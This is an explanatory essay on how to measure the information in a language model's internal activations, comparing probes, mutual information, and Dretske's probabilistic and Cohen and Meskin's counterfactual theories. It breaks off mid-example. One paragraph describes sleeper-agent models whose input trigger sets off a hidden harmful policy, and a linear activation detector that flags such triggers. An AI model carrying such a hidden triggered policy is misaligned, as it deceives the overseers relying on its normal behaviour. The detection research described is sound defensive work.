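# Measuring the information a model's internal activations carry about its inputs

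## What is being measured, and what must a measure get right?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate results, each a list of numbers. People who study language models want to know how those numbers relate to the input text, such as whether anything in them halfway through the model tracks that a sentence is in the past tense, a film review is hostile, or a statement is false. If so, the numbers are usually said to "carry information" about that property. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives this phrase one exact meaning. Philosophers have proposed others, and in some cases the numbers carry information under one meaning but not another.

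### Activations, concepts and probes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a chosen part of a network produces for one input. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer updates a vector for every token. The activation therefore depends on the layer and token chosen. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits the model at one such point into an upstream part, which maps the input *s* to an activation *h(s)*, and a downstream part, which maps *h(s)* to the output. Activations often have thousands of entries, all unlabelled.

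For purposes of measurement, a concept is a property of inputs, treated as a label that each input has or lacks. "She walked home" has the label *past tense* and "She walks home" lacks it. The word "concept" doesn't imply anything mental here. Someone has to label the inputs before anyone can study how the activations relate to those labels.

A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict the concept from activations. Suppose she wants to know whether the activations at layer 10 carry information about tense. She labels a thousand sentences by tense, runs them through the model, and records the activation at the last token of each. She trains the probe on eight hundred pairs of activation and label, then checks its predictions on the other two hundred. She doesn't change the language model. The most common probe is linear, which means it multiplies each number in the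 activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "past" if the total exceeds a threshold. This creates a flat boundary in the space of possible activations, and everything on the "past" side is the probe's decision region for the concept. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can have a decision region of almost any shape.

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), probes predicted tense and aspect with F1 scores above 90% from the embedding layer, and scored even higher in later layers. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) The embedding layer only looks up a vector for each token, but a high score there is unsurprising because English shows tense largely in the form of the verb. Spelling probably doesn't fully explain how models represent grammar, though.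 *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) studied Llama 3 and Aya-23 with a different method, which breaks activations down into many separate features. For most grammatical concepts, several features mattered in nearly all the languages tested, which English spellings such as "-ed" cannot explain.

### Uncertainty in bits

A probe's plain accuracy does not by itself measure how much information an activation carries. If nine in ten sentences were in the past tense, a probe could score 90% by ignoring the activation and always answering "past".

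To turn results into amounts, one starts from how uncertain the label was beforehand. Entropy measures this. For a concept *Z* whose possible values *z* have probabilities *p(z)*,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

and the unit is the bit. If half the sentences are in the past tense, H(Z) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If nine in ten are, it is about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "past" is usually right. If all of them are, it is zero. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, glosses entropy as average surprise, which avoids talk of anybody's state of mind.

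The probabilities come from the reference distribution, which is the population of inputs used to calculate them. Harding ties this population to the task on which the researcher evaluates the model, because the inputs of a sentiment classifier are very different from those of a program that completes code.

The next ingredient is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the activation has only two possible values, high and low, and that the thousand sentences fall out like this:

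| | Activation high | Activation low |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 450 | 50 |
| Not past tense | 50 | 450 |

The probability that a sentence is in the past tense is 0.5. The conditional probability that it is in the past tense, given that the activation is high, is 450 out of 500, or 0.9. So a high reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the tense, and by symmetry so does a low one. The average of what remains, over all the readings, is the conditional entropy H(Z | h). Mutual information is the difference between before and after:

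I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. When the activation and the concept are independent, reading the activation doesn't change the entropy of the concept, so the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Yetman notes, so the tense of the sentence carries the same 0.53 bits about the activation.

Suppose only 100 of the thousand sentences are in the past tense, but the activation behaves as before: high for nine in ten past-tense sentences and for one in ten of the rest. There are then 90 high readings from past-tense sentences and 90 from the others, so a high reading means "past" only half the time. Reading "high" as "past" and "low" as "not past" is right 90% of the time in both populations, but the mutual information falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.21. A figure in bits is therefore hard to interpret without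 knowing the reference distribution used to compute it.

### What would have happened otherwise

Mutual information is a property of a population. Philosophers have also approached the question with counterfactual conditionals, which say what would have happened in a single case had it been different: "If this sentence had not been in the past tense, the activation would not have been in this region." The name is slightly misleading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the antecedent (the "if" part) can be true. A doctor can say that if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he shows now, and offer this as a reason to think that Jones did ingest it.

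Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* sets out the received view, on which such a conditional is true when, among the possible situations where the antecedent holds, the consequent holds in all those closest to the actual one. For "She walked home", the closest situations in which the sentence is not in the past tense are presumably ones where it reads "She walks home" or "She will walk home", not "Light travels faster than sound". The conditional is true if the activation leaves the region for each of the near variants.

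Much there depends on what counts as close. Philosophers usually define closeness by weighting the respects in which two situations resemble each other, and they disagree about the weights. Kment's paper opens by offering counterexamples to the best-known proposal, David Lewis's. The problem remains for language models. A researcher can rewrite the sentence and run the model again, which is easier than running a similar test on smoke or thermometers, but in choosing the rewrite she is still judging which alternative is closest.

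The two tools can give different results because mutual information depends on the whole population of sentences, while a counterfactual about one sentence depends only on its near neighbours. An activation may be a poor guide to tense over a large share of the population even though the counterfactual about "She walked home" is true. The tools also fit different ways of talking about information. Mutual information is information *about* a variable, such as tense, whatever its value. Philosophers have mostly tried to say when a signal carries the information *that* something is so. On the probabilistic theory, a signal carries the information that a fact holds by changing the probability of that fact (in Fred Dretske's strict version, by raising it to 1). On the counterfactual theory, it carries that information if the signal would not have occurred had the fact not held.

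### Present, extractable, used

People who say that a model "encodes" tense tend to conflate three questions: whether the information is present in the model's activations, whether a fairly simple probe could extract it, and whether the rest of the model uses it.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish the information a signal contains from how easily it can be read, using examples from neuroscience and computing. The signals leaving the retina contain the information about which object a person is looking at, but they need much more processing before a linear decoder could identify the object. In the extreme case, an encrypted file contains the original document, but only someone with the key can read it. Baker and colleagues also cite image classifiers in which a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers but not from the input.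 Those layers compute everything from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the pose than the pixels did, but they make the pose easier to read.

A low probe score is hard to interpret, because the property may be missing or the probe may be too weak to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, calls it a misuse of probing to conclude from a low score that the property is missing.

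A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Yetman gives the example of his map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. He uses the map to navigate, without relying on what it carries about the ink. To find out whether a model uses what its activations carry, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

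Which of the questions matters depends on what the measurement is for. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off a hidden harmful policy. A simple linear detector on the activations distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. That is enough for an alarm, which works whether or not the model itself relies on the direction the detector reads. Someone who wants to explain why the model misbehaves also needs to know whether the model uses that direction, which the detector does not show.

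### What a measure should do

A measure of the information that an activation carries about a concept should have the following properties.

1. It should be zero when activation and concept are independent, because then reading the activation leaves everyone exactly as uncertain as before.
2. It should come in degrees, because researchers want to compare layers and models, and these differ in how well they separate past from present.
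3. It should allow for error, because probes on natural text go wrong some of the time, and a standard of perfection would leave hardly any activation carrying anything.
4. It should behave sensibly for conjunctions, because a model needs combinations: to get the verb right in "The dogs were barking" it has to have both past tense and plural subject.
5. It should behave sensibly for chains of signals, because a deep network is one.
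6. It should not count an accidental correlation as information, because a correlation that merely happens to hold in one collection of sentences may vanish in the next.
7. It should apply to a single input, because people want to explain particular outputs and particular mistakes.
8. Researchers should be able to estimate it from finite data, because they have thousands of labelled sentences and never the whole population.

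Under the Conjunction principle from philosophy, whatever carries the information that B and the information that C also carries the information that B and C. Demir (2008), in *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities*, calls this one of the basic properties of information flow. Under the converse principle, simplification, whatever carries the information that B and C also carries the information that B. Both principles seem obvious, but it is less clear what form they should take once a measure allows for error. A reader who is 90% sure of the tense and 90% sure of the number may be only about 80% sure of both.

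The corresponding rule for chains is the Xerox principle, so called because a copy of a copy should still have the text on it: if A carries the information that B, and B the information that C, then A carries the information that C. For amounts of information there is a theorem in the neighbourhood, the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot raise its mutual information with the source. A late layer can have no more information about a sentence than the earlier activations that feed into it, provided one counts all of them. (The vector at a single token *can* gain information from one layer to the next, because a transformer moves information between tokens.)

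Accidental correlation is the property on this list that researchers worry about most visibly. Baker and colleagues' loosest notion of representation requires an internal state to depend statistically on the thing it represents, and the dependence must not be spurious. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that really detects how common a word is, since the two are correlated in ordinary text. One check is to test a probe on data where the concept and the suspected stand-in are not correlated. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) did this for a probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probe might have been detecting plausibility instead, which can be tested separately because a sentence can be grammatical and absurd. The probe did substantially worse on plausibility benchmarks than the probability the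 model assigns to the whole sentence, but better on grammaticality benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the probe was not just detecting plausibility, though other stand-ins remain untested. The problem is also hard to eliminate. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides activation space into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, and acknowledges that in practice the second part will probably never be free of information about the concept.

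A measure must apply to single inputs if it is to help explain individual mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early transformer, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation concerns one sentence and one activation, so mutual information, which is an average over many inputs, doesn't directly show whether it is right. If the activation is fixed at one value, it is a constant, and its mutual information with any variable is zero.

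The table above had only four cells, but each activation contains thousands of continuous numbers. Two sentences are unlikely ever to produce the same vector, so we can't estimate the conditional probabilities by counting examples in a finite dataset. A probe avoids this problem by generalising from its training examples, but the estimate then depends on the probe. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can do well by exploiting noise, and that a small test set makes this harder to detect.

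Two further properties are desirable, but a measure cannot fully have both. First, it should not depend on how the network encodes the information. Training determines arbitrarily which unit in a layer does what. If we shuffle the units and rewire the next layer to match, the network still computes the same function, so the measured information should stay the same. Second, the measure should reflect how hard the information is to read, because a later layer or a safety monitor has limited means of reading it.

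Encrypting every activation with a strong cipher shows the conflict. Anyone with the key can reverse the encryption, so no information is lost, and a fully indifferent measure must give the same value before and after. A measure that is sensitive to difficulty must give a lower value after encryption. The same conflict arises in practice when comparing the raw text of a sentence with a late layer, which are related roughly as the retina's output is to the visual cortex. On an indifferent measure, the text scores at least as high as any layer for every concept, and a deep network can at best avoid losing information. On a sensitive measure, a late layer can score higher than the text, which is surely part of what people mean when they say a model has learned a concept.

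A measure could fall between the extremes, staying the same under re-encodings that a simple reader can undo, such as a reshuffling of units, and changing under those it cannot, such as the cipher. Usable information is one such measure. It is the reduction in uncertainty that a restricted family of predictors can achieve, so whoever uses it has to choose the family.

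## How does the probabilistic theory define carried information?

The best-known probabilistic definition comes from Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Dretske wanted a theory of what information one particular signal carries, so he started from Shannon's probabilities but did not use Shannon's averages. We can average *how much* information two messages carry, but Dretske points out in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) that there is no meaningful average of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married.

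### Dretske's definition

Let *r* be a signal, *B* a possible fact about its source, and *k* whatever the receiver already knows about the source. Then *r* carries the information that B if and only if

P(B | r, k) = 1 and P(B | k) < 1.

Dretske's fuel gauge carries the information that he has some petrol left if the probability that he has some, given the reading, is 1. For a language model, the signal might be an activation in the region that a probe classifies as past tense. This signal carries the information that the sentence is in the past tense if only past-tense sentences produce activations in that region and the tense wasn't already certain.

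Dretske illustrates *k* with a game of chess. A signal that an opponent's knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another, provided the receiver already knows that the opponent's other pieces occupy the remaining squares it could have moved to. For a probe, the make-up of the dataset plays the role of *k*. If every sentence is in either the past or the present tense, an activation that rules out the present tense carries the information that the sentence is in the past tense. If the dataset also included future-tense sentences, the same activation would no longer carry that information.

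Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information, so a definition of information that mentions knowledge looks circular. He answers that one can eliminate *k* by applying the definition repeatedly, until one reaches signals whose information depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, says that to his knowledge nobody has spelled out how to do this. Scarantino's own theory replaces background knowledge with background *data*, a set of propositions that may or may not be known to anyone. This suits probes well, since a description of the dataset can serve as *k* regardless of who has read it.

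The second half of the definition excludes anything that was already certain. No signal carries the information that 2 + 2 = 4, and if every sentence in a dataset is in the past tense, no activation carries the information that a sentence is in the past tense. This creates a small exception to simplification, because an activation in that dataset could carry the information that a sentence is past-tense and plural without carrying the information that it is past-tense.

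On this definition, information is never false. Dretske says misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He also insists that the probabilities reflect lawful dependence. Suppose that, by coincidence, D's phone rings whenever A dials B's number. Dretske denies that the ringing carries any information about A, because he thinks a coincidence doesn't change the conditional probability. So he doesn't use "probability" to mean a simple count of cases.

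### Why nothing below 1 will do

Dretske thinks any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones and someone draws one that you can't see, you don't know that it is red, so he sees no reason to say you have the information that it is. His other two arguments, about conjunctions and chains, are arithmetical.

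Suppose we set the threshold at 90%, and an activation makes it 90% probable that a sentence is in the past tense and 90% probable that its subject is plural. The conjunction is false whenever either part is false. If the two errors never happen together, their probabilities add up and the conjunction is only 80% probable. If they are independent given the activation, it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Only if they always happen together does the conjunction stay at 90%. In every other case the activation carries the information that the sentence is past and the information that it is plural, but not the information that it is past and plural. Dretske finds this unacceptable, and it gets worse as concepts are added:

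| Number of concepts, each 90% probable | Errors never coincide | Errors independent given the activation | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

A stricter threshold only postpones the trouble. At 99% each, it takes 69 independent concepts to bring the conjunction below one half.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. Probes on the model's activations then predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would get the whole board right about one time in three (0.983 to the power 64 is roughly 0.33). The errors probably cluster,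 since a single move can flip several discs, so the true figure is likely to be higher, but it can't be calculated from the error rate for single squares alone.

A threshold of 1 avoids this problem because each concept then has an error probability of zero, and these probabilities sum to zero for any number of concepts.

The argument from chains concerns the Xerox principle. Suppose that when an activation lies in region A, the sentence is 90% likely to be about a bird (B), and that a sentence about a bird is 90% likely to be about an animal that can fly (C). How likely is C, given A? The two figures alone don't fix the answer. One needs a further assumption, the Markov condition, which here says that once we know whether the sentence is about a bird, the region makes no further difference to the probability of flight. Then

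P(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × P(C | not B).

The last term covers sentences about things that fly but aren't birds, such as bats. The total lies between 81% and 91%, and is 82% if one in ten of the non-bird sentences is about something that flies. So the chain will usually fall below the 90% threshold even though each link meets it. After ten links that each get both "yes" and "no" right 90% of the time, the probability is about 55%, barely above chance.

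Without the Markov condition the result can be far worse. Imagine a thousand sentences, of which 500 are about birds, and 450 of those are about birds that fly. Fifty sentences fall in region A: 45 about penguins and 5 about furniture. A sentence in the region has a 90% chance of being about a bird, and a sentence about a bird has a 90% chance of being about one that flies, but no sentence in the region is about a bird that flies. The data processing inequality relies on the Markov condition, which complete layers of a network satisfy because a later layer depends on the input only through the earlier ones. But a decision region is a very coarse summary of a layer, and chains of regions and concepts often won't satisfy the condition.

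The Markov condition is unnecessary when the probability is 1. If every bird could fly, every bird sentence in region A would be about something that can fly, regardless of what else distinguished the region.

Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, accepts this arithmetic and rejects Dretske's conclusion. That conjunctions are less probable than their parts is, he says, a standard fact about probability, and people rightly become more sceptical of a conclusion as it comes to depend on more pieces of evidence. As for chains, what happens is a "decay of information", which we expect and allow for whenever people copy things. (Anyone who has photocopied a photocopy will see his point.)

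Suppes and Dretske can both be right, since Suppes is mostly talking about amounts of information and Dretske about the information *that* something is so. Someone who says that an activation carries the information that the subject is plural seems to invite others to combine this with similar statements, which is safe only if the statements are certain. People don't invite this when they say that the activation carries half a bit about grammatical number.

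### What certainty costs

Dretske's standard allows for neither partial information nor error. An activation that raises the probability of the past tense from 50% to 99.9% does not carry the information that the sentence is past, just as an activation unrelated to tense does not. If a region contains a single present-tense sentence, none of the activations there carry the information that the sentence is past, including those for the thousands of past-tense sentences that the probe classifies correctly. The Othello probes have a 1.7% error rate, so at least some of the regions they use must fail the standard.

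Suppes discusses an example from the philosopher Barry Loewer's review of Dretske's book, in which the click of a Geiger counter carries the information that a radioactive source emitted an alpha ray. Suppes objects that in real experiments the counter gives some false alarms and misses some rays, and that it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveyed no information. Only the false alarms count against Dretske's definition, which requires the probability of a ray given a click to be 1. Missed rays don't affect that probability, but a single false alarm lowers it below 1.

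Dretske anticipated this difficulty. He admits that a voltmeter's spring could weaken or a prankster could tamper with its wires, but argues that we don't count these possibilities as noise when we say what the needle indicates. We treat a stable background, which he calls the "channel conditions", as fixed, and give departures from it probability 0. This works better for tampering than for ordinary error. Scarantino grants that a doorbell's wiring might be a channel condition, but points out that children also ring doorbells and run away, and that this alone brings the probability of a visitor below 1.

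A researcher could defend a probe in the same way, by treating clean, grammatical text as a channel condition and excluding garbled sentences. She would have to choose this condition before looking at the results, because any probe would reach probability 1 if she could exclude every sentence it got wrong.

A probability of 1 is even easier to reach if we treat the exact activation as the signal. Two sentences hardly ever produce the same vector, so each vector in a dataset comes with one sentence and one label. The frequency of that label given that vector is therefore 1 for every labelled concept, even one that no probe could learn to find. So when Dretske's definition is applied to counts from a dataset, it gives interesting answers only if the signal is something coarser that many inputs share, such as a decision region.

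### The probability of a cause given its effect

An activation is an effect of the input, so P(B | r) is the probability of a cause given its effect. Loewer objected that such inverse probabilities have no good objective interpretation. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin, who proposed the counterfactual theory in 2006, cited this objection as a reason to avoid probabilities.

Each of the three usual interpretations of probability causes trouble here. If a probability is a frequency, a coincidence can produce a frequency of 1, and Dretske wants to exclude coincidences. If it is somebody's degree of belief, information depends on minds, but Dretske hoped to explain minds in terms of information. If it is a propensity, meaning the physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, then the probability of fire given smoke makes no sense, because smoke has no tendency to produce the fire that came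 before it. Philosophers call this last problem Humphreys's paradox. It also affects mutual information, because the usual formula contains the same kind of probability, that of a cause given its effect.

Demir, whose main charge against the counterfactual theory concerns conjunctions, replied in *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities* by appealing to the symmetry of mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) = H(h) − H(h | Z).

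The right-hand side conditions only on the cause, so we can calculate the same number without the probability of a cause given its effect.

Dretske's own definition can also be restated in a similar way, even though it doesn't use mutual information. If B was uncertain beforehand, as the definition requires, P(B | r) is 1 exactly when P(r | not B) is 0, which means the signal never occurs without the fact. The restated condition doesn't use the probability of a cause given its effect.

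The reply is less complete for anything short of certainty. In the two populations compared earlier, the probabilities from cause to effect were identical, yet a high reading made the past tense 90% probable in one and 50% probable in the other. So those probabilities don't determine the answer unless we also know how common the past tense is. H(h) on the right-hand side depends on that figure, and anyone who wants an objective theory still has to explain what makes the figure correct.

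Cohen and Meskin answered Demir differently in *Counterfactuals, Probabilities, and Information* (2008). They conceded the point about symmetry but argued that symmetry is unwanted in a theory of content, which explains what a state is about. For example, an activation might be about the tense of a sentence without the tense being about the activation.

This counts against mutual information as a complete theory of content. It also counts against a theory that requires only that the signal r make the fact B more probable, since B then makes r more probable too. It doesn't count against Dretske's definition, which can hold in one direction only. Suppose a region contains only past-tense sentences but misses half of them. A sentence in the region is then certain to be in the past tense, but a past-tense sentence has only a 50% chance of being in the region.

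The symmetry of mutual information is probably not a problem for people who study activations. Yetman requires an internal state to have more than zero mutual information with a feature, but this is only one of his four conditions for representing the feature. The others concern whether the system can exploit the information and whether doing so helps produce its behaviour. He notes that symmetry would be a problem if representation consisted only of carrying information. The other conditions make representation run in one direction, because a feature such as tense doesn't exploit activations.

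### Who chooses the population?

A researcher with a table of counts can calculate inverse probabilities as easily as forward ones. But in a network, the same text always produces the same activation, apart from rounding differences, so there is no physical chance between input and activation. If a past-tense sentence has a 90% probability of producing a high activation, that means only that nine in ten of the past-tense sentences in this collection do so. Every probability, forward or inverse, comes from the choice of texts. Demir's reply therefore adds no objectivity here, and the remaining part of Loewer's objection is the question of who chose the collection and why.

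This is a case of the reference class problem. Scarantino discusses an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them along the Earth's magnetic field towards water with less oxygen, which in the northern hemisphere means towards magnetic north. A magnet that points north is a good guide to where the oxygen is low if we count only bacteria in the northern hemisphere, but a much worse one if we count bacteria in all the oceans. We could draw the boundary of the class anywhere, even in the shape of a star around one bacterium.

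Millikan proposes using the samples that the animal or its species has actually encountered. The nearest counterpart for a language model would be its training text or the text it processes in use. These may differ from each other, and both differ from a thousand tidy sentences, half of them in the past tense, written for a probing experiment.

The choice of dataset affects Dretske's standard and a graded measure in different ways. Suppose an activation lies in a certain region whenever the text contains a word that ends in "-ed". In a dataset of pairs like "She walked home" and "She walks home", every sentence in the region is past tense, so the probability is 1. If someone adds "The tired man sleeps", the probability drops below 1. By Dretske's standard, the region then no longer carries the information that a sentence is past tense, even for "She walked home", although the model hasn't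 changed. Mutual information would barely change if the dataset were large. But changing the proportion of past-tense sentences can change mutual information a good deal, while a probability of 1 stays at 1 as long as no new kind of sentence is added.

A perfect score on a sample doesn't establish that the probability is 1 in the population. If 200 randomly chosen sentences in the region are all past, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

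Scarantino accepts that a signal is informative only relative to background data, but he holds that once the data are fixed, the amount of information it carries is objective, just as a car's speed is objective relative to a given observer. He reads the probabilities as degrees of support or of rational belief. This removes the problem about causes and effects, but he admits that it also means giving up Dretske's hope of a wholly mind-independent quantity. For someone measuring a network this is a modest sacrifice, because everyone who counts the same dataset gets the same frequencies. She does need to describe the population as part of the claim, for example by specifying the sentences over which she measured information about tense.

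### From certainty to degrees

Most later probabilistic accounts don't require certainty, only that the signal change the probability of the fact. In *Information without truth* (2010), Scarantino and Piccinini require the fact to be more probable given the signal than given its absence. Nicholas Shea had proposed much the same in 2007, but he also required the correlation to hold for a common natural reason within some region of space and time.

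Raising a probability is different from making it high, as Stegmann explains in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*. If a fact holds 70% of the time whether or not the signal is present, the signal does not raise its probability. Conversely, a signal can double a fact's probability from 1% to 2%. It would be odd to say that this signal carries the information *that* the fact holds, so Scarantino prefers to speak of information *about* it.

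His 2015 theory separates two things that Dretske's definition combined. One is incremental information, which a signal carries about a fact whenever it changes the probability of the fact, up or down. The other is overall support, which is simply how probable the fact is once the signal is in. Dretske required an increase and also overall support of 1. Scarantino lets both vary, and measures the increment by

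log₂ [P(B | r, d) / P(B | d)],

where *d* stands for the background data. The result is positive if the signal makes B more probable, negative if it makes B less probable, and zero if it makes no difference.

In the table of a thousand sentences, half of them in the past tense, a high activation gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, in favour of the past tense. For the alternative, it gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits, which matches the mutual information calculated earlier. Shannon's mutual information is therefore an average of the graded quantity defined for one signal and one fact.

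In the population where only one sentence in ten is past, the same high activation gives 2.32 bits in favour of the past tense, because it raises the probability from 10% to 50%. The increment is much larger than before, although the overall support is much smaller. This is why Scarantino thinks that a full statement of what a signal carries must list both figures for every possible state of the source. The increment alone would make the signal look better in this population, even though anyone who inferred the past tense from a high activation would be wrong half the time.

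These accounts also allow a signal to carry information about something that isn't so. A monkey's eagle alarm can raise the probability of an eagle when there is none, and Scarantino says the alarm then truly indicates that an eagle is more probable than before. *Natural probabilistic information* (Kraemer, 2015) similarly puts the probability into the content of the information. This greatly weakens Dretske's argument from conjunctions. An activation can indicate that the past tense is 90% probable and that a plural subject is 90% probable, and the two statements don't conflict. The probability that the sentence has both is somewhere between 80% and 90%, and has to be measured separately.

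Scarantino's version no longer rules out accidental correlations. He imagines that all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket happen to be silver. Given that background data, learning that a coin is in the pocket carries the information that it is silver. Scarantino is happy with this result because he wants to separate carrying information from carrying it reliably. He acknowledges that the correlation won't extend to new cases, since a copper coin would have stayed copper if Goodman had pocketed it.

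A similar problem arises with the probe that identifies parts of speech by how common a word is. In ordinary text, an activation in the probe's decision region does raise the probability of "noun" or "verb", so the probe gets full credit under a measure of probability-raising. To withhold that credit, we would have to ask what the activation would have been if the word had been just as common but a different part of speech. We can answer that from a table of frequencies only if the table happens to include such words.

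## How does the counterfactual theory define carried information?

On Cohen and Meskin's counterfactual theory, in the form discussed in *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information*, a signal A carries the information that B if and only if the following conditional is non-vacuously true:

if B had not held, A would not have occurred.

On the counterfactual theory, A carries the information that B if A would not have been the case had B not been the case. Logicians write this as ¬B □→ ¬A, where ¬ means "not" and □→ marks a counterfactual "if ... then". For example, a thermometer's reading of 70°F carries the information that the room is at 70°F if the thermometer would have read something else had the room been at some other temperature.

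On the counterfactual theory, as on Dretske's definition, information can't be false, because A and B must both be actual. If a probe classifies "She walks home" as past tense, the activation doesn't carry the information that the sentence is in the past tense, because the sentence is in the present tense. This limits how far the theory can explain mistakes. If BERT did treat the noun "waltzes" as a verb, its activation can't have carried the information that "waltzes" was a verb.

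The word "non-vacuously" distinguishes the stronger version of the definition from a weaker one that requires only that the counterfactual be true. On the standard semantics, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is automatically true, since there is no situation in which the antecedent holds and the consequent fails. So "if 2 + 2 had not been 4, this activation would not have occurred" is true of every activation. Under the weaker version, every signal therefore carries every necessary truth, whereas the stronger version excludes necessary truths from what a signal can carry.

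Dretske's definition and Cohen and Meskin's both exclude necessary truths, but Dretske's also excludes any fact that holds throughout the dataset. Under Cohen and Meskin's definition, an activation may well carry the information that its sentence is in the past tense even if every sentence in the dataset is, because someone could still rewrite the sentence in the present tense and check whether the activation changes.

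Scarantino points out that Dretske's 1981 book contains a second definition of carried information, which requires it to be a *law* that the signal would not have occurred without the fact. Cohen and Meskin keep the counterfactual but don't require it to be a law. Loewer had suggested something similar in 1983, and Cohen and Meskin repeat in *Counterfactuals, Probabilities, and Information* that they are happy for people to treat their proposal as a notational variant of his.

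### Receivers, certainty and chains

The conditional runs from the fact to the signal, so it doesn't use the probability of a cause given its effect, which Loewer had objected to in Dretske's theory. It also doesn't mention what a receiver knows, so it avoids the apparent circle in Dretske's account of knowledge. Dretske, who had accused the philosopher Kenneth Sayre of a similar circularity, defended his own reference to the receiver's knowledge by saying that it matches how people ordinarily talk. Cohen and Meskin doubted that it does, and didn't think a technical notion had to follow ordinary talk anyway.

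Cohen and Meskin's definition doesn't require certainty either. The activation for "She walked home" carries the information that the sentence is past as long as the activation for "She walks home" falls outside the region. An unrelated sentence such as "The tired man sleeps" doesn't affect the result, though it was enough to rule it out on Dretske's standard. Cohen and Meskin thought this an advantage, and it surely is one for probes on natural text.

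A drawback of the counterfactual theory is that information doesn't reliably pass along chains. *Properties of Information Flow* notes that the Xerox principle holds for Dretske's information but fails in standard logics of counterfactuals. Suppose a probe answers "past" whenever a text contains a form like "walked". The closest non-past variant of "She walked home" is "She walks home", whose activation falls outside the region where the probe answers "past", so the activation for "She walked home" carries the information that the sentence is in the past tense. The past tense carries the information that the text has a finite verb (a verb marked for tense), because the text couldn't be in the past tense without one. But the closest text with no finite verb may be "Having walked home", whose activation stays in the region. In that case, the activation for "She walked home" doesn't carry the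 information that there is a finite verb.

The chain fails because its two premises concern different alternatives. Haze, in *Sufficient Conditions for Counterfactual Transitivity and Antecedent Strengthening*, shows that, on a plausible assumption about when counterfactuals are true, such a chain always holds if every situation relevant to the conclusion is also relevant to each premise. This example doesn't meet that condition, because "Having walked home" is relevant to the conclusion but not to the premise about the past tense, which concerns only "She walks home".

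Cohen and Meskin welcomed the restriction because an unrestricted Xerox principle helps push a probabilistic theory towards requiring a probability of 1, which they found too demanding. The restriction is awkward for deep networks, though. Even after showing that a late region tracks an early one and that the early one tracks tense, a researcher still has to test directly whether the late region tracks tense.

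*Properties of Information Flow* lists another principle as failing: if A carries the information that B, then A and C together carry it too. But this principle holds on Cohen and Meskin's definition, because the signal is in the consequent of their conditional. If A would not have occurred without B, then A and C would not both have occurred without B. Adding detail to a signal therefore never loses information, which matters a great deal for activations.

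In their reply to critics, Cohen and Meskin presented the counterfactual theory as an alternative that might serve some purposes better than the probabilistic theory, and said that choosing between the two means weighing their advantages and disadvantages. If someone is content to require a probability of 1, they said, that requirement is no reason to abandon the probabilistic theory.

### Four shells and a peanut

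The best-known objection uses a game that Dretske invented to show why the receiver's knowledge matters. A peanut is under one of four shells, and two players know this. The first has already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty, but the second hasn't. Both now watch someone lift shell 3, which is also empty. The peanut is under shell 4.

The probability that the peanut is under shell 4 rises from 1/2 to 1 for the first player, a gain of one bit on Scarantino's measure, but only from 1/4 to 1/3 for the second, a gain of about 0.42 bits. On Dretske's definition, the empty shell carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4 to the first player but not to the second, which fits what each can work out.

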